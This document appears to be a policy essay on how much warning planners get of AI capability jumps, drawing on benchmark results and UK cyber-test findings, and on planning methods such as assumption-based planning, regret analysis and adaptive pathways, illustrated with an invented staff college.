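| Planner | Weight on the panel | Weight on the fast view | Weight on a stall | Chance of AGI by 2039 |
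|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Undecided | 60% | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Expecting rapid progress | 40% | 50% | 10% | 54% |

The two planners disagree far more about AI than about whether a plan for 2040 should prepare for it. Even if the sceptical planner ignored the fast view and gave equal weight to the panel's forecast and to a stall in progress, he would still face a risk of about one in eight that AGI arrives by then. The planner who expects rapid progress puts the chance that it won't arrive by then at 46%.

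## How much warning would planners get?

A planner who is unsure whether machines will catch up with people could wait for clear signs before changing the plan. This works only if the institution can respond in the time between the first signs and the loss of human superiority. On several recent tests, AI systems went from failing almost all the tasks to passing most or nearly all of them within about sixteen months, which is less time than many institutions need to change course.

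### From failing a test to passing it

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. The problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The table combines results from that page, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

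| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model when the test came out | About 5% |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6%, on a corrected set |

AI scores rose from about 5% to saturation in fourteen months. A planner who waited for a score above 30% before acting would have had about eight months left.

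The corrections make the last step look bigger than it was. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. If a correct solver would have been marked wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was already more than half of that. This is a rough guide, since some of the errors may not have affected the scores. But anyone watching the published scores in early 2026 probably had less time left than the scores suggested.

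OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions. This access could have given its models an unfair advantage, but the earlier results show no sign that it did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, although the difference could be due to chance.

Saturation doesn't mean that machines have overtaken mathematicians at everything. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a harder test of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). However, a rising score on this test would come too late to give planners early warning that machines were approaching expert level, because experts had not solved these problems themselves.

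Progress on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small interactive worlds with unexplained rules, gave even less warning. The best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the standard test set-up. On its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, the best score took about sixteen months to rise from under 5% to 92.5%.

These tests are not a fair sample, because they attract attention partly for how fast scores on them rose. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and Naam found much slower growth in the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete. Planners might get six to sixteen months' warning of a fast advance.

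### One model, two scores

A model can't play ARC-AGI-3 without a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The standard harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

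OpenAI changed the harness to keep Sol's reasoning and to summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%, because the test gives more credit for using fewer moves.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score. But ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own runs, in which OpenAI's memory features raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With those features on and its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%.

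Both scores are useful. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. A planner measuring the pace of progress should therefore compare scores from that harness, while one who wants to know what an opponent could do today should look at the best score from any harness.

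Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the pace of progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a thirteenfold rise. With the standard harness, the rise was eightfold.

A model can also score low on a test despite already having the ability to do better. Changing two settings tripled Sol's score on the public puzzles, so its 7.8% was a badly misleading measure of how far machines were behind people.

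ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer moves than AI. Within six months of the test's release, Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

### The UK institute's revised trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute often tests leading models before their release, but it too has had trouble keeping up. Its method for estimating time horizons is similar to METR's, but it uses hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and an 80% success rate. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes.

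In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. It then reported on two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which did much better than either trend predicted. In May it could not yet tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Task length has to double about 4.9 times to go from 16 minutes to eight hours. Counting from November 2025, that would happen by early 2029 under the first estimate and by autumn 2027 under the second. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

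Six tasks are too few to measure a horizon precisely, and the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of its full task set. However, the February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months whichever model was left out. The institute also limited how much text each model could process so that it could compare old and new models. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

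After Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network in April, the institute built harder simulations. One of them, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

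On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every run they completed of Zero Energy, the institute's new cybersecurity test. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute said the test "was solved the first time we used it", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so the test had given it no advance warning.

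Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. This may have made the test easier, so the institute's forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. The result is also weaker evidence about real attacks, because the models' usual safeguards were off and the network had no human defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

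### What can hide a coming surprise?

Companies know what their unreleased models can do before anyone else does. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Mathematicians could check the proofs but could not try the model on their own problems.

In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points, on a question that mathematicians had studied for nearly 80 years. This was a public sign of rapid progress about four months before Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4. But outsiders get such a sign only if the company decides to publish.

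According to Inc. Russia, the AI Security Institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a November letter that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn what AI can do much later than its developers do.

AI can also look better than it is when only its developer reports the results. Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but did not disclose how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve (Willison, 2026). The model would seem far more reliable if it had solved ten of twenty problems than if it had solved ten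 of a thousand.

Planners also can't track progress well when tests run out of hard tasks. The longest task in the UK institute's set takes an expert 12 hours, and METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours. The best models' scores on such tests would stay near the top whether the models stopped improving tomorrow or became much better. Planners therefore need harder tests to detect either a stall or a breakthrough.

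None of these tests measures strategy in a crisis. An army could lose its commanders' advantage there without any published score having risen first.

### Why officials missed DeepSeek

Signs of an AI advance are sometimes public, but the people who need to see them don't. Before DeepSeek's R1 shocked officials in Washington, its progress had been visible for months in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity, according to the Hoover Institution. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and researchers.

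They also blame a failure of imagination. US export controls had limited China's access to the most advanced chips, and outside observers assumed that Chinese companies could not build a leading model without them. Chinese engineers got more out of weaker chips by tailoring their software to the hardware. Programmers had known how to do this for decades, but the practice had fallen out of favour as computing power became cheap. The observers made much the same mistake as Dreyfus about chess, because they ruled out a result after considering only one way of achieving it.

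Better contact with researchers could have given officials months of warning about DeepSeek. It would have helped less with Zero Energy, which surprised the specialists too. Even a good warning can fail if it comes so early that leaders are busy with more immediate threats, or if they think the event is too unlikely to prepare for.

### How long do institutions need?

A bachelor's degree usually takes three years in England, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point study for four. A US Army officer typically serves for more than twenty years before becoming a colonel. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, about forty months after it was first proposed in April 2021.

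When students began three-year mathematics degrees in September 2025, the best AI systems could solve very few Tier 4 problems. By the start of the students' second year, Astra had solved nearly all of the problems. Universities could still change what they taught these students in the remaining two years, but the students had already chosen their subject.

Large technical projects can take even longer. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence system. The project may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The table shows how much the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would increase during different delays, at each of the institute's two estimated rates.

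| Response | Time needed | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the G20 summit of November 2027 | 1 year | 3 times | 6 times |
| Educating a new group of graduates | 3 years | 23 times | 200 times |
| Building GCHQ's system | 5 years | 180 times | 7,000 times |

The institute does not present its trend as a forecast, and the trend could easily stop holding within five years. But a revision after only three months changed the expected growth over a five-year project by a factor of nearly 40. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

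Governments can do some things quickly. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI on 30 November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also said the world could not wait for the G20 summit a year later (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Advice and committees rely mostly on people already in place, but an army that needs a different kind of colonel may have to start by training cadets.

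### Adoption takes longer, but not for everyone

Planners may get more warning than the test scores suggest, because adoption lags behind capability. An employer has to buy a system, connect it to existing work and learn when to trust it before it changes many jobs. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that most American households did not have electric light until almost 70 years after Edison developed his bulb, although smartphones and language models have spread much faster.

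Adoption figures from 2026 support this. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, AI use would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms, and many firms that use AI will not replace anyone with it.

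Schools and employers may therefore have several years between a machine's success on a test and a large change in the number of jobs. People looking for their first job may have less time, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it lays off experienced staff.

Criminals can move faster because they don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, and a failed attack may cost them little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may reflect better detection or reporting.

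Attackers face delays too, because companies put safeguards on their public models and people monitor many real networks. The safeguards offer much less protection once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, has the same ability. The AI Security Institute estimates open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute thinks open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

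How much warning an army gets depends on how quickly its opponents adopt AI. If its own commanders would take five years to trust a machine to plan a campaign, a rival willing to accept more mistakes might take only one year.

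## How can planners hedge against being wrong?

An army that may get so little warning can't wait for a forecast it trusts. Planners have developed several methods for acting without one. They look for a plan that does tolerably well whether or not people keep their advantage, instead of the best plan for the most likely future.

In an invented example, a staff college teaches army majors to plan campaigns. In its own planning, the college assumes that people will be better than machines at strategy until 2040, so it is hiring experienced planners as instructors and is about to sign a fifteen-year lease on a building full of seminar rooms.

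### Planning for an assumption to fail

Researchers at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners start with an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on, and ask which could plausibly fail before the plan ends (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, *Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). Dewar's 2002 book of the same title calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends on it.

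For each load-bearing assumption that could fail, planners choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show it is failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more or less likely to hold, and hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails. Dewar's example is a couple planning to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

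The hard part is imagining how an assumption could fail. For one Army plan, Dewar and his colleagues asked 16 experts to suppose they knew nothing of the previous 30 years. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions before judging whether the Army's way of operating still suited the world. One question was whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. An officer trying this for the staff college might ask whether any army had let a machine plan a campaign, or whether generals still rejected machines' plans.

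Some actions can wait. Dewar and colleagues ask whether planners will get warning of a failure early enough to act and, if there will be no warning, whether the organisation could act quickly enough afterwards. On recent tests, planners would have had about six to sixteen months' warning of a fast advance. The college could buy software in that time, so it can put off that purchase. Retraining instructors and trying out a new course might take three years, so the college should start that work now.

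The method needs people who know the plan well and outsiders willing to question it. It can't reveal a danger that none of them imagines. Planners also usually examine each assumption separately, because ten assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. This is a weakness when planning for AI, since a single advance could undermine several assumptions at once. It could mean that machines plan better than the college's graduates, that the army needs fewer graduates, and that the instructors can no longer judge good work.

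### Signposts for the staff college

The triggers below are invented, but a real college would need equally specific numbers. Without them, its leaders could explain away each new result.

| What the college watches | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison of human and AI campaign plans, every six months | Judges prefer the AI plan in 35% of pairs | Double the number of students on a trial course in supervising machines |
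| The same comparison | 45% or more, twice running | Start converting the whole college |
| Officers' changes to AI plans in wargames | Changes make the result worse as often as better | Teach officers to set aims and limits instead of correcting details |
| Foreign military exercises | Two confirmed cases of a machine drawing up the main plan | Repeat the blind comparison within a month |
| Signs that AI is disappointing | Judges prefer the AI plan in under 20% of pairs for two years | Move money back to teaching people to plan |

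For the blind comparison, a team of majors and instructors writes a plan for a fictional crisis, and an AI system writes another for the same crisis. Retired commanders choose the better plan without knowing which is the AI's. With 100 independent pairs, chance alone could move the result by about 10 percentage points either way, so the college waits for two high results before converting. It keeps the crises secret so developers can't train their systems on them. Judges may still prefer a plan because it is well written, so the college also plays out some of the plans in wargames, though nobody can be sure which plan would have won a real war.

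Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. They found technological signposts clearer than political ones but easier for a rival to fake. An army can observe a weapon test, for example, but a single UN peacekeeping mission doesn't show that the UN has replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A foreign exercise is a poor signpost because one exercise proves little and a rival could stage it to mislead, so it triggers only another test. The college would also need an intelligence agency to watch for such exercises.

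The college hedges mainly by running a trial course in supervising machines for one seminar group in ten. The course produces instructors and teaching materials that the college could quickly use for everyone. The college also negotiates a way out of its lease and teaches each major a second skill, such as logistics or negotiation.

One shaping action is to have officers practise against AI opponents so that they become better strategists. The army could also invest in training for crises where machines have few past cases to learn from. But it should first decide whether it wants people to stay ahead. A machine strategist that ended wars with fewer deaths might be good for the army and the country, even if it made the college's main course obsolete. Participants in the Army workshop that Dewar and colleagues describe sometimes struggled to agree whether a changed world would be better or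 worse.

### What is a hedge worth?

The college can keep its plan, hedge, or switch fully to machines. The table gives invented costs for each choice, on a scale where being caught completely unprepared costs 100 units. It also gives each choice's regret, which is how much more it costs than the best choice for that future.

| Choice | Cost if people stay ahead | Cost if they don't | Regret if people stay ahead | Regret if they don't |
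|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Hedge | 10 | 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Switch fully to machines | 60 | 5 | 60 | 0 |

Switching turns out badly if people stay ahead, because the college will have replaced good human planners with worse machines. Hedging has the smallest maximum regret, at 25, compared with 95 for keeping the plan and 60 for switching. A planner who wants to limit regret and has no idea how likely the assumption is to fail would therefore hedge.

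If *p* is the chance that the assumption fails, the average costs are

keep: 100*p*
hedge: 10 + 20*p*
switch: 60 − 55*p*

Hedging costs less on average than keeping the plan when *p* is above 12.5%, and less than switching when *p* is below about 67%, so the college doesn't need a precise forecast. The War College team's wording allowed a 15 to 29% chance that commanders would no longer be the sole decision makers. If the risk to the college is similar, hedging costs 13 to 16 on average, while keeping the plan costs 15 to 29 and switching costs 44 to 52.

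The college will probably spend 10 units on a hedge it never needs, and a hedge isn't worth having if it costs too much. If hedging cost 31 units more than keeping the plan when people stay ahead, and 20 more than that when they don't, it would never have the lowest average cost. The college should then keep its plan if the chance that people don't stay ahead is below about 39%, and switch if it is higher.

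The 30 is the most doubtful number in the table because it is right only if the college gets enough warning to use its hedge. In the next table, that cost is higher and the others are unchanged.

| Cost of hedging if people don't stay ahead | Chances of failure at which hedging is cheapest | Largest regret from hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5–67% | 25 |
| 50 | 17–53% | 45 |
| 70 | 25–43% | 65 |

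In the bottom row, switching fully to machines has a maximum regret of 60, which is lower than that of hedging. A planner who looked only at maximum regret would now switch, even if the assumption had just a 10% chance of failing. At that chance, switching would cost about 55 on average, against 10 for keeping the plan. Maximum regret is a useful guide when nobody can estimate the chances, but it can lead to bad decisions when people have even a rough idea of them.

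### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which applies this kind of test on a much larger scale. Analysts run a plan through a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions, then look for what the failures have in common. They change the plan to address those failures and test it again. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

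In an early application, Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax alone with a combination of the tax and subsidies for clean technology, testing both in 1,611 futures that were all consistent with the previous fifty years of economic history. The tax alone did best when clean technology spread easily and climate damage was low. Otherwise the combination did better, and when it did worse, the difference was usually small. People who disagreed about the climate could still agree on when each policy made sense.

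For the staff college, analysts could vary their assumptions about when machines catch up, how much warning there is, how long instructors take to retrain and how reliable the machines are. They might find that the hedge fails mainly when the warning lasts less than a year. The college could then run a larger trial course so it would need less time to convert.

Robust decision making needs a model of how planners' actions affect outcomes, and building one can cost more than a small organisation can afford. Economists have reasonable models of how technology spreads, but nobody has a well-tested model of how better strategy changes the outcome of a war. If every simulated future assumes that officers can recognise a bad AI plan, the analysis will miss the possibility that they can't, even after thousands of runs.

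### Deciding when to decide

Adaptive pathways come largely from water management. The Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues set out the method in 2013. Planners work out the conditions under which each policy would stop meeting its aims, and which other policies could then replace it. A flood wall, for example, might be adequate until the sea rises by half a metre. The city does not have to know when that will happen, but it must start its next defence early enough to finish in time and keep the land it will need free of houses.

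Suppose converting the college would take four years without the hedge and one year with it. The table uses the earlier example, in which machines need fourteen more years of progress at the old rate to match experienced commanders.

| Pace of AI progress | Machines match commanders | Latest start without the hedge | Latest start with the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 2040 | 2036 | 2039 |
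| 1.3 times the old rate | 2037 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Twice the old rate | 2033 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Three times the old rate | 2031 | 2027 | 2030 |

The hedge gives the college three more years to learn which row it is in. But adaptive pathways work best when conditions change slowly and measurably, as sea level does. AI's skill at strategy may not change that way. The UK's Zero Energy test gave no advance warning, and the college could also get none if judges preferred 10% of AI plans in one comparison and 60% in the next.

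Planners can use real options to estimate how much being able to wait is worth. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. A real option is a similar right over a project, such as the right to delay, expand or abandon it.

The college's lease costs 2 units a year for fifteen years. For an extra 3 units, the landlord will let the college leave after five years. Leaving then would save 20 units, so the option is worth buying if the college has more than a 15% chance of wanting to leave by then. If the college is as likely to want a bigger building as to leave, the right to rent the floor above might be worth buying too.

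Keeping options open is most valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and planners expect to learn more before they have to make it. This is a strong reason not to dismiss experienced strategists too soon, because an army that can cancel a software contract in months would need about twenty years to replace a lost generation of colonels.

The standard formulas for pricing options require an estimate of how widely a value might vary. Traders can get this from past share prices, but there is no market price for human superiority in strategy. Waiting can also be dangerous if a rival acts first. Real options are therefore more useful to the college for negotiating leases and contracts than for deciding when to trust a machine with a campaign.

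### What if people lose the skill?

The college also has to prepare for AI that performs worse than expected, breaks down or loses its connection during a war. Officers might then have to plan without it, and they might have become worse at that if they had used AI for every plan.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. When working without AI, these doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced it, but in only 22.4% afterwards.

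Critics have good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, when they do much of the searching. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it. The study is a reason to test for skill loss, but it doesn't show that AI caused any.

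Aviation may be a closer comparison for military planners. Margondai and colleagues cite 2014 research by Casner and colleagues on pilots who relied on automation. The pilots largely kept their hand-flying skills but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Staff officers need these mental skills when a plan goes wrong.

Evidence from older tools points the other way. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A combined analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That link doesn't prove that technology protected them, since people whose memory is failing may stop using it. Generative AI could also affect skills differently, because it can do the reasoning and writing that earlier tools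 left to people.

The college could find out by running its own experiment. It could randomly assign half of its seminar groups to use AI in every exercise and the rest to use it in only half of the exercises. At the end of the year, everyone would plan a campaign without AI. If those who had used AI in every exercise scored at least 10% worse than the others, the college would require more unaided practice. Random assignment would avoid the colonoscopy study's problem of comparing different groups of patients.

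Until the college has results, it could require majors to complete one exercise in four without AI. This takes time away from learning to work with machines, but the loss is small compared with having nobody who can plan when the machines fail. The army would also have to keep some human planning posts open, because officers can't become experienced strategists if machines do all the junior work they used to learn from.

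### Scenario exercises can mislead

In a scenario exercise, people act as if an assumption had already failed. Dewar and colleagues retell the best-known success story, about the oil company Shell, from a book by Peter Schwartz. Shell's planners imagined that oil prices might collapse, while other companies assumed they would stay high. Shell avoided overpaying for oil fields and rival companies. After prices fell, it bought reserves at half their price six months earlier.

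Exercises can also expose unnoticed practical problems. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal officials could clash over the response. A similar exercise might show the staff college that nobody has the authority to overrule an AI plan at night.

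A good story can mislead planners because it seems more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario requires a breakthrough, a rival who adopts it immediately and a crisis in the same year. If these events are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all three is only 12.5%. Yet Montgomery and Nelson explain that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a simple one, because the events seem to fit together. People may also fixate on the first scenario they hear, or be too frightened by it to consider how likely it is.

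Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although one was very unlikely. Preparing for such an attack encouraged the country to keep weapons ready for rapid launch, which made an accidental war more likely. A staff college that rehearsed only wars decided by machines in minutes could make a similar mistake by recommending that commanders give up control.

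They also criticise the idea that a country must treat a 1% chance of a terrible threat as a certainty. At a 1% risk, using the college's costs, keeping the plan would cost 1 on average and hedging would cost 10.2. Hedging would then make sense only if a failure cost about ten times as much as the college assumed.

They advise keeping scenarios close to what technology and organisations can do now, and in November 2020 they warned against scenarios that need machine-learning approaches that don't yet exist. This prevents fantasy, but it can also stop planners from imagining a surprise. Anyone who followed the rule strictly would have excluded the training method behind reasoning models, which changed many forecasts four years later. The college could instead assume an unexplained jump in AI's abilities and keep everything else realistic, including slow purchasing and confused officials.

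*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares ways of thinking about AI's future, from novels to expert surveys. Avin considers role-play and other participatory exercises among the most promising, provided they are realistic and use good data. A role-play makes participants respond to one another's decisions, which a written forecast can't do. However, Avin's conclusion led to the development of a role-playing exercise, Intelligence Rising, so an independent test would be more convincing.

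The technology publisher O'Reilly gives a useful example of planning for AI that disappoints. It compares a future in which AI soon does most mental work with one in which AI spreads slowly, like earlier technologies, and looks for strategies that suit both. One is to run most tasks on small local models in case electricity becomes scarce. For an army, local models would also keep working if an enemy cut the network. But O'Reilly doesn't estimate what its strategies would cost, and some may be too expensive even if they suit both futures.

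### Are Hoover's recommendations enough?

In their Hoover paper, Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that governments question their assumptions, play the part of rivals, scan research and patents, and rehearse their responses to a surprise. They also recommend a permanent devil's advocate to argue for possibilities that leaders dismiss.

Langan Riekhof and Lin's most useful proposal may be to change what officials investigate after a surprise. Reviewers usually ask why intelligence agencies failed to give a warning. Under the proposal, they would also ask why leaders ignored warnings and had no backup plan, and what harm their inaction caused. The head of the staff college would then have to answer for failing to fund a hedge, even if nobody had predicted the exact date of a breakthrough.

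The paper is less helpful on what to do first. It gives no costs or triggers for its recommendations and no evidence that they reduce surprise, though it describes itself as a starting point. It says that papers, patents and commercial activity provide "ample early warning" of new technologies, which fits DeepSeek but not models that companies keep secret. Governments would need access to unreleased systems as well as a better understanding of public sources.

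A devil's advocate can also become a ritual if everyone knows that the person is paid to disagree. The college could have an officer, as its advocate, argue once a year that machines had already overtaken its graduates, and let that officer order one extra blind comparison using a new set of crises. The college's leaders would have to allow the comparison even if they rejected the argument.

### Slowing AI down

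Pacing AI development is the most ambitious shaping action. If progress is running at twice the old rate and machines are on course to match human commanders in 2033, returning to the old rate now would delay that until 2040. Armies and schools would have seven more years to prepare.

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Lifland and his colleagues go further and want an industry-wide pause.

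Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump also opposed a slowdown and vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in September.

Pacing AI development could give tests, laws and training time to catch up. But people would wait longer for AI's benefits, and a country that slowed down could fall behind one that didn't. Governments would need a way to check that rivals were keeping to any agreement to slow down. Leading companies might also benefit from rules that slow their competitors, though this doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

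Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to evaluators could provide better signposts by giving outsiders evidence about unreleased models, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did. The commitments would not slow AI by themselves, and the staff college has almost no influence over the pace of AI, so it should use such evidence and keep its hedges. If governments did agree to slow down, the college would benefit from having kept its human planners.

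### Do these methods improve outcomes?

Little evidence shows that any of these methods leads to better results. Dewar and colleagues say that tracking one plan over time can't prove that assumption-based planning works, unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. They propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test because people can enjoy a method and learn from it without making better decisions.

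Dewar gives an example from late 2000, when his team noticed that a manufacturer's plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar says the fall did not take the company entirely by surprise, but it was not fully prepared. The method had identified the assumption that failed, but he doesn't show that this reduced the company's losses.

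Shell's story is more impressive, but companies that prepared for a price collapse that never came are less likely to appear in books about planning. Researchers have tested some of the tools of robust decision making in laboratories and with real planners, but its developers accept that it needs much more evaluation.

A fair test would randomly assign similar organisations to use one of these methods or their usual planning process. After several years, researchers would compare how quickly the groups noticed failed assumptions, how much their hedges cost and how much damage they avoided. Major surprises are rare, so the study would need many organisations or many years. For now, the best argument for these methods is that they make planners state their assumptions and work out costs they might otherwise ignore.

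### False alarms and surprises with no hedge

Signposts can fail because people stop believing them. Suppose the college's assumption has a 5% chance of failing in any year, and the signpost catches 90% of failures but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About one alarm in three will be real. After two false alarms, the college's leaders may ignore a real one.

If the college waited for two independent signposts of this quality to agree, about 81% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss 19% of failures instead of 10%. Two signposts may also be wrong for the same reason, for example if both depend on claims by one company. It is better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. The college's 35% trigger leads only to a larger trial course, so a false alarm wastes some money but doesn't close a working college.

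No hedge would help against some surprises. A rival might use a machine strategist to win a war before the college could retrain anyone. Or machines might become so much better at strategy that no course could teach an officer to judge their plans. In either case, the college would have used 10 units on its hedge and still suffered the full loss of 100.

This possibility makes hedging less attractive, but it can still be worthwhile. If the hedge works in half of all failures and is useless in the other half, its average cost when the assumption fails is 70, halfway between 30 and 110. Hedging then has the lowest average cost only when the chance of failure is between 25% and about 43%. When retraining can't help, the army needs protection that doesn't depend on having the better strategist, such as dispersed forces, spare supplies and a reliable way to talk to its rival before a crisis becomes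 a war.
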